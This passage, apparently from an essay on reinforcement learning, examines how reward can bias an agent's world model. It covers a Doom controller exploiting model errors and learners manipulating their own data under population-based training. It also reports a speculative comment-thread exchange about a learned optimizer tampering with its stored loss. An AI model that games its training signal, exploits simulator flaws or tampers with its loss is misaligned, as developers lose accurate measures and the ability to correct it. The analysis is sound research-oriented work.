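If C is the KL divergence, the best belief multiplies each probability by exp(u/δ) and rescales. This is VMBPO's formula, with δ in place of the inverse temperature, and for the lottery with δ = 1 it again gives the high prize a probability of 88%. If C is a version of the chi-squared distance, the person assigns the high prize a probability of 75%. The expected prize is then 2.5, and subtracting the distortion penalty of 0.25 makes the lottery worth 2.25 to that person.

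| Agent | Believed chance of the high prize | Sure amount it would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary rewards | 50% | 2 |
| MnM, corrected reward | 75% | 2 |
| Economic model, chi-squared cost, δ = 1 | 75% | 2.25 |
| MnM's model, ordinary rewards | 75% | 2.5 |
| VMBPO, or economic model with KL cost, δ = 1 | 88% | 2.43 |
| Return gradient alone | 100% | 3 |

Three of these agents have the same belief but value the lottery differently. We therefore can't predict how badly an agent with an optimistic world model will choose unless we also know how it scores its plans. Training on return alone corresponds to setting the penalty for inaccurate beliefs to zero.

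The form of the cost can matter as much as its size. With the chi-squared cost, a person whose δ falls to 0.5 becomes certain of getting the high prize, which Burgh and Melo call cognitive censoring. They show that some other costs allow the reverse, where a person assigns a positive probability to the best outcome even though the evidence rules it out. Neither can happen with the KL cost.

A companion paper, *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025), considers a person who can freely raise the probability of any outcome up to some multiple of its true probability, but no further. This person attends only to the best part of the range of outcomes and prefers gambles with rare, large prizes. Suppose the limit is five times the true probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of 11 and a 90% chance of 1 has an average payoff of 2, the same as our lottery. The person raises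 the chance of 11 to 50% and values the ticket at 6, compared with 3 for the lottery.

The economists cite real behaviour that fits this picture, such as people at risk of Huntington's disease who decide not to take a genetic test. Involuntarists accept that people can protect a belief indirectly by avoiding a test. Read literally, however, the models describe a person choosing a belief directly, as one chooses an action. But the formula would fit equally well if an unintended process produced the belief, so a good fit would not refute involuntarism.

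In the economic models, the belief is also valuable in itself because the person enjoys the anticipation. An artificial agent gets no reward for expecting a reward. But training with the return gradient treats forecast reward as if the agent had received it, which affects the belief in the same way.

### The case for optimism in exploration

A cleaning robot that estimates the chance of an open door at 0.1 stays at the dock and never finds out that the true chance is 0.5. Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to separating model fitting from action selection. An agent that fits its model only to data and then acts as though the model were true can settle on a model that is accurate for the actions it takes but wrong about those it has stopped trying.

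The errors that remain are mostly underestimates. A robot that overrates the door will try it, get less reward than it predicted, and correct its estimate, but it won't get that correction if it underrates the door.

Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy in 1982, which was to bias the model towards high returns. After *n* steps, their method picks the model that maximizes

α(n) × best return under the model + average log-likelihood of the data

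The weight α(*n*) has to shrink to zero, while *n* × α(*n*) grows without limit. If we multiply the formula by *n*, the weight on return becomes *n* × α(*n*) and the second part becomes the total log-likelihood. The log-likelihood keeps growing for actions the agent keeps trying, so the evidence eventually outweighs return. If the agent stops trying an action, the evidence about it stays the same while the weight on return grows, so the agent eventually tries it again.

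Suppose the robot found the door open once in ten attempts and has waited at the dock ever since. If the return is measured by the dock's value and α(*n*) = 0.1/√*n*, the robot goes back to the door after about 290 steps, when the preferred estimate jumps from 0.1 to about 0.38. It then collects new data, and the estimate can approach 0.5. Kumar and Becker proved that such an agent learns the true model and the best policy in the long run.

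Mete and colleagues added a similar term to DreamerV3 so that the return gradient reached its world model. For each imagined step, the term makes the predicted next state more probable if the outcome was better than the critic expected, and less probable if it was worse. They gave it a weight of only 0.0001. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the average score rose from 97% of a human player's to 153%.

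That average exaggerates the benefit. By mean score, the optimistic agent did better than ordinary DreamerV3 on 14 games, worse on 11 and the same on one. Krull and Up N Down account for nearly all of the rise. In Krull, its median run scored lower than DreamerV3's, so a few exceptional runs must have raised the mean. The results are more convincing for tasks with rare rewards, where the theory predicts a benefit. The agent did better at two such control tasks and, after much longer training, scored nearly twice as much in the game Private Eye.

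The size of the weight matters a great deal. At 0.1, performance on one control task collapsed. The main experiments also kept the weight constant, which doesn't meet the conditions of the 1982 proof, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that their version converges.

Optimism has a cost that grows with the model's errors. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the return an agent loses in each episode into two parts:

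loss = (best true value − value the agent expects) + (value the agent expects − value it gets)

If the robot believes the door is open 80% of the time, it expects 5.71 from going. Suppose the door is really open only 10% of the time, so going is worth 0.95 and the best choice is to wait, which is worth 2. The first part of the loss is the value of the best choice minus the value the robot expects, or 2 − 5.71 = −3.71. The second part is the value it expects minus the true value of going, or 5.71 − 0.95 = 4.76. Together they give a loss of 1.05. Optimism makes the first part negative, but this helps only if the second part shrinks as the agent learns.

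With neural networks it may not. Pacchiano and colleagues found that an agent that keeps several models and acts on the most favourable one can fixate on the least accurate one, so that most of the experience it gathers is useless or even harmful. When they reduced this error, optimistic agents matched the best methods of the time on simulated control tasks.

The need to explore is a reason for optimism about what to try, but that optimism doesn't require a biased world model. Older optimistic methods keep the maximum-likelihood estimate alongside a range of models that are still consistent with the data, then plan with the model in that range that predicts the most reward. The optimism affects the agent's actions without biasing its estimate. However, this range is very hard to calculate for a large neural network, and the main practical attraction of biasing the model directly is that it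 avoids this calculation.

### Whether value-equivalent training is wishful

Value equivalence is not a wishful standard, because a model fails it whether its value update is too high or too low. In the lottery, the standard requires 1 + 2*t* = 2, so *t* must be one half. MnM's optimistic model fails because it gives an update of 2.5 with ordinary rewards.

The losses that engineers use in practice are less reliable. In the lottery, the usual sampled loss, which compares one prize drawn from the model with one real prize, averages

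(2t − 1)² + 4t(1 − t) + 1 = 2

whatever *t* is. The first term is the error we want to reduce. The second is the variance of the model's own prizes, and it exactly cancels any change in the first. Training on this loss would leave a wishful belief where it was, but it would do the same for a gloomy one.

Such losses are biased towards models with too little randomness, not towards models that predict good outcomes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, correct this by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the lottery, the corrected loss is (2*t* − 1)² + 1, which is lowest when *t* is one half. Across 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. On larger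 simulated tasks, it clearly helped a humanoid robot but made less difference for a robot dog.

A related bias affects the value estimates themselves. *λ-models* (2023) had already shown that MuZero's way of learning the model and the values together can give a biased answer in random environments, even if the true model is available. That paper and a later analysis by Voelcker and colleagues trace the bias to comparing an imagined state with a real one that needn't match it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to draw a ticket that pays 1 or a ticket that pays 3. A model with exactly the right odds can still imagine the first ticket when the agent draws the second, and training then moves the value of the first ticket towards 3. Over many draws, both tickets end up with a value of 2. The bad ticket looks better than it is and the good one looks worse, so this bias isn't wishful either. It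 doesn't arise with a deterministic model like the original MuZero's.

Self-generated targets are a more serious complication. MuZero's value targets in Atari depend partly on the agent's own estimates, and agents tend to act on whichever estimate is highest. Suppose two actions are both worth 2, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The higher estimate is 3 about 75% of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 2.5. An agent that uses the higher estimate as its target therefore has a target that is too high on average, even though neither estimate is biased.

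If the lottery's model learned from a target of 2.5 instead of the actual prizes, *t* would settle at 0.75 under the reward-prediction gradient. This is the same belief as MnM's, but it comes from a signal that only trains the model to match its target. A stop-gradient on the target wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't make the target correct.

When the discount factor is high, the observed rewards in the target only slightly reduce the effect of errors in the value estimate. With a factor of 0.99 and five observed rewards, an overestimate of 0.5 still raises the target by 0.48. In board games, MuZero avoids this problem by using the final result instead of an estimate.

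This bias does favour rewarding outcomes, since it comes from selecting high estimates. But evidence corrects it, whereas the return gradient would keep raising *t* even after a million draws. As the agent tries the actions it overrates, real rewards bring the estimates down, and the bias disappears once they are accurate.

TD-MPC2, whose model learns partly from values, overestimates them, but not consistently. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports persistent overestimation that gets worse on tasks with many joints to control, such as making a humanoid robot run. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that the planning that hurt MR.Q also significantly increased its overestimation, while TD-MPC2 overestimated less. MRS.Q, a new agent in the same paper, kept the planning and greatly reduced the bias. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), on a simulated dog-running task, TD-MPC2's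 estimates were too high early in training but too low by the end, a reversal that a systematic bias towards high estimates would not produce.

Evidence can correct the estimates only if the agent acts on them. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that some agents of this family replan from stored situations and train the policy to copy new plans that the agent never carries out. If a plan looked good only because of an error, the agent may never collect the data that would reveal the error.

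## How reward can still shape beliefs after the gradients are cut

Reward trains an agent's policy, and the policy determines which evidence reaches the world model. Reward can therefore influence the agent's beliefs even when the code keeps both reward signals from reaching the model. A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because it only removes a derivative that the software would otherwise compute, and this influence passes through the world outside the software.

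Reward also shapes beliefs despite the stop-gradient when designers keep whichever model's agent scored best. A planner that searches for a model's mistakes can do similar damage without changing the model. A stop-gradient is of real help only when a forecast changes the event it predicts, and even then it helps only partly.

### Choosing the evidence

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes describes the choice of evidence as a loophole that lets reward shape beliefs. A self-supervised world model learns from sensory input, but the agent's decisions affect what the agent looks at, reads and pays attention to. Someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent can't will themselves to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking too hard about how unsound this method is. Their world model then picks up the belief from those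 stories through self-supervised learning.

A robot could do something similar without planning to. Suppose the rich eccentric again pays the cleaning robot 100 whenever its estimate *p* is above 0.9, and engineers have blocked both reward signals from *p*. The door is open half the time, but a caretaker always props it open at noon. When the robot happens to try the door mostly at noon, *p* rises above 0.9 and the robot is paid. Reward therefore trains the policy to visit at noon, and *p* climbs towards 1. The return gradient has changed only the policy, and every update to *p* has matched what the robot saw.

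Seeking ordinary rewards often makes estimates too low instead. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove this for procedures that return more readily to options that have done well. Suppose a robot can try two doors, each open half the time. It tries each once, then makes a third attempt at whichever did better, choosing the first door if they tie. On average, it will estimate that each is open only 44% of the time. This is because the robot is more likely to retry a door that was open on the first attempt, which tends to lower that door's average, and may never retry one that was closed, which leaves its estimate too low.

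Other habits make estimates too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that the average is biased upwards if good results make the agent stop collecting data sooner. If the robot tries a single door until it opens and then stops, its observed success rate averages 69% for a door that is open half the time. Reward can therefore distort beliefs in either direction, depending on whether good results lead the agent to keep collecting data or to stop.

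These results apply to simple averages, but a learner that accounts for how it gathered its evidence is harder to mislead. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that intentionally biased inquiry is impossible, meaning that nobody can investigate a question in a way that they expect to produce mostly favourable evidence. Probability theory gives this view some support. If someone thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, the estimates they might hold after an inquiry, weighted by how likely each is, must also average 30%. Someone who knows that a search will return 50 stories whether or not the claim is true should learn nothing from finding them.

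The reader in Byrnes's example gets around this by not thinking about how they chose the stories. The robot doesn't need to avoid the thought, because its model stores a single number for the door and can't record the time of day. One remedy, which Demski suggests, is to give the model information about when and why the robot looks.

Byrnes recommends that people make being wrong less unpleasant and take pride in habits such as looking for flaws in their own plans. Byrnes expects a sufficiently smart AI to develop such habits by itself, because accurate beliefs are useful, but doubts that designers can remove the loophole entirely. If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, it will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. If it can't, Byrnes doubts that it could do innovative science at a human level. This last claim is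 weaker than the one before it, because it is a prediction about what such systems can achieve, made in 2023 with GPT-4 as an example.

Involuntarists already accept that people can influence their beliefs by choosing what to read, so the robot's noon visits don't make it less like a person. Its ability to wedge the door open doesn't either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston recognised a kind of control that requires some cooperation from the world, such as opening a door or turning on a light. He called it direct, though many philosophers would now call it indirect. A robot that wedges its door open has this kind of control over *p* and makes its belief true, whereas visiting only at noon leaves the belief false for the rest of the day.

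Separate training and involuntary belief share this loophole, and it may well be worse in the machine. A person needs some time to read 50 slanted stories and some effort not to notice what they are doing, while the robot's policy can find the noon visits by trial and error. Engineers can close the loophole completely by training the model only on recordings that the agent had no part in choosing, a remedy that people lack for their own beliefs. But the model may then be wrong about situations that only the trained agent would reach.

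### Finding the model's mistakes

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a model on recordings of this kind, and their agent then learned to exploit the model's errors. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside this model, and it was the only part trained on the return.

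In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing during some games. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it started to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

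Their remedy was to make the model more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controller from the least random model was no better than chance. At that model's temperature of 0.10, though, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. Any policy would have looked excellent there, so the result isn't the clearest example of exploitation. Higher temperatures made the model's errors harder to exploit, but when the temperature was too high, the model became too difficult to learn from.

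Exploiting a model's errors harms decisions without changing the model's beliefs. In Doom, the model's parameters stayed the same while the controller learned, so the model's forecasts for any given situation did not change. The controller learned to seek out situations where those forecasts were wrong in its favour. In the lottery example, by contrast, the return gradient moved the agent's estimate towards the high prize.

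Even if a model has no overall bias, an agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast tends to overrate that plan, and the effect grows with the number of plans. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest forecast will then be too high by about 1.5 on average. With 100 plans, it will be too high by about 2.5. The agent ends up too optimistic about its chosen plan, much as a wishful thinker would, but this happens because it chose among the forecasts, not because it altered them.

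*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether better models could prevent this. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real world. The paper proves that if the model's ranking of policies differs from the true one at all, even by treating two unequal policies as equal, then some pair of policies is reversed, unless the model or the world gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. Considering only policies that are close to the best doesn't prevent these reversals.

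A false model can still be safe if it ranks every policy correctly. The robot that puts the chance of an open door at 0.8 is wrong, but it correctly prefers going to waiting. A model that is proper value equivalent for every policy is also safe, because it gives each policy its true value. This favours value equivalence, but only for the reward the model was trained on. A model can also be exploitable because of an error that has nothing to do with hope. For example, a robot that puts the chance at 0.1 stays at the dock because its model wrongly ranks waiting above going.

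The paper also works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and the world can't favour opposite policies by more than ε each, provided that

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and δ is the largest difference between the model's probability for any event on the next step and the true probability. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, the right-hand side is 11, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.91. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same guarantee requires δ to be about 0.0001. A worst-case guarantee for long-range planning therefore requires a nearly perfect model.

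One remedy is to plan only a short way ahead and replan often. *Dream-MPC* reports little difference between predicted and actual returns on the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It suggests that short forecasts and replanning at every step explain this, but it analysed only this task in detail.

Another remedy is to penalize plans that enter states where the model is uncertain. This makes the agent's choices more cautious without making its forecasts more pessimistic. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. Without it, the policy earned more reward inside the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty lowered the reward in the model but narrowed the gap between the policy's performance there and in the simulator.

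Engineers can also repair the model itself. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two imagined runs and asking which is more realistic. Training then raises the chosen run's probability under the model relative to the other's. The wording of the question can change which run people choose. Suppose one run reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone judging success at the task may prefer the first, which could reinforce the error, while someone judging realism should prefer the second.

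In tests on 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the accuracy of the model's forecasts from 87.6% to 97.2%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues concentrated the comparisons where the model was most uncertain. When they trained models from scratch without this targeting, they needed about a million comparisons to match 1,000 recorded steps. In those tests, a program that knew the true rules replaced human judges, so the method's performance with real people is less clear.

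The most direct way to correct the model is to train it on new experience. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes a robot-training system called World-VLA-Loop that feeds the updated policy's experience back into the model. It does this because a fixed model fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. But the policy then determines the model's data again, which reopens Byrnes's loophole. A separate exploration policy that isn't trained on task reward would avoid the loophole, but it might miss the states that the task policy tends to visit.

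A stop-gradient can't solve the problem without also preventing useful learning. In Dreamer, blocking the return gradient before it reaches the actor would stop the actor from using it to learn good plans as well as illusory ones. A stop-gradient would also have no effect on Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which learned by an evolutionary method that doesn't use gradients.

### Keeping the models that score well

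Engineers usually train several versions of an agent and keep the one that scores highest. If the versions have different world models, reward selects among those models even if no gradient from the reward reaches them. In the Doom experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber treat the world model's temperature as a setting to tune according to the agent's score.

The effect depends on which score the engineers use to choose the temperature. The score in the real game leads them to 1.15, which makes the model harsher than reality, while the score inside the model leads them to 0.10, where the monsters never fire. Selecting models by imagined return favours whichever model predicts the highest return, so it has much the same effect as letting the return gradient train the model.

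Selecting by real return favours models that lead to good actions, even if other models are more accurate. The two robots described earlier estimated the chance of an open door at 0.21 and 0.8, when the true chance was 0.5. The first robot's model was more accurate, but the second robot earned twice as much, so selection would keep the second. If the door were open only 10% of the time, selection would keep the first, because it waits at the dock. Selection can keep optimistic or pessimistic errors if they lead to good actions.

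But with the eccentric's payment, if engineers test many robots and keep those that earn the most, they will keep the ones that put *p* above 0.9, however often the door is open. The population of robots will then have a wishful bias, even if each robot learned its estimate from evidence alone.

One remedy is to choose world models by their accuracy on recordings they haven't seen, and to use reward only for choosing policies. This can reduce performance because a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better actions, a problem called objective mismatch. Testing the winner again on new episodes sacrifices less performance, but it only corrects the winner's score, which is probably too high because the engineers picked the highest, and doesn't change which beliefs were kept.

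### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term performativity for the influence of predictions on what they predict. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when a child holds the door open more often for a confident robot, or self-negating, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake.

In the earlier example with the child, where the door was open with probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*, ordinary training settled at an accurate forecast of 0.6, but an optimizer that accounted for its own influence went to 1. Treutlein and Hudson generalize this result in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. When a stop-gradient keeps a predictor from optimizing its effect on the world, its equilibria are fixed points, which are forecasts that remain accurate after the world reacts to them. Without the stop-gradient, training may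 favor an inaccurate forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict.

The stop-gradient does not determine which fixed point the predictor reaches. Suppose the child holds the door open 90% of the time if *p* is above 0.5 and 10% of the time otherwise. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are then both self-fulfilling, and training leads to whichever is on the same side of 0.5 as the robot's first estimate. The higher forecast is better for the robot because, by the earlier formula, 20*p*/(2 + *p*), always going is worth about 6.2 when the door is open 90% of the time, compared with 2 for always waiting. Engineers who try several starting estimates and keep the best-scoring robot will end up with 0.9. Reward has influenced the belief, but the belief is true, so this is closer to coming to believe a light is on by switching it on than to wishful thinking.

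Fixed points can also be hard to find. When the child reacts only mildly, repeated retraining approaches the fixed point. A first forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, and so on towards 0.6. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that when predictions affect outcomes more strongly, finding even an approximately stable forecast can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

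In most training, the software never computes how an answer will affect later data, so there is no derivative to stop. In *Partial Agency*, Demski expects little manipulation anyway, because the part of a network responsible for it has to share the gain. Suppose manipulation loses that part 1 point on one question and gains 10 points on the next. If 20 parts, including the manipulating one, share the gain equally, each gets 0.5. The manipulating part is then 0.5 worse off, while the other 19 gain without losing anything. Over time they displace it, and the manipulation stops.

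Demski adds in the comments that this argument doesn't require the questions to be independent. The argument also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis gains weight by predicting well, whether or not it made the data easy to predict.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners manipulate their data when they can. In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest forecast for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the average squared error per round is 2 with honest forecasts and about 1.25 with manipulation. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent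 predicted zero for both numbers, as Demski's argument would suggest.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss was the same, but learners now often manipulated the data, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Selection copies a whole learner, so the part that manipulates survives together with the parts that benefit, and Demski's argument no longer applies. Treutlein and Hudson similarly argue that an automated search that ranks training methods by their total loss would favour those that steer outcomes, so it could bypass a stop-gradient.

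In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always raises its reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its present reward should defect, and those trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method did. Population-based training again changed the result, and many learners cooperated.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, also failed this test, even without selection. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards, but it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. They attribute this to a correlation in its data. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets the reward for repeated cooperation (0) or repeated defection (−0.5). Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting would earn a higher reward in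 any given round.

The researchers' remedy, called context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any manipulation. This reduced the problem to nearly its original level in both tests. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and users who disliked the selection tended to leave. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The simulation was built to allow such changes, so it shows that selection can amplify them but doesn't measure how common they are in real services.

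Wei Dai objected that a network might become an optimizer that aims at a low stored loss and tampers with it. This objection doesn't depend on selection between learners. Someone replied that such a complicated goal was unlikely to arise, and Wei Dai answered that a simpler goal would perform worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough training might still favour the dangerous one. Another commenter described how the goal could change gradually. A system that aims at accurate answers might learn that a memory location always holds the same value as the right answer, and start aiming at that location instead.

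Demski accepts that the argument about shared credit offers little protection here. A learned optimizer is a single structure that receives all the credit for its own plans, and few other parts of the network could use them. The discussion was speculative and cited no experiments. Such a goal seems unlikely in a small world model that only forecasts the next latent state, but a stop-gradient against reward would not prevent it, because the ordinary prediction loss would be what produced it.
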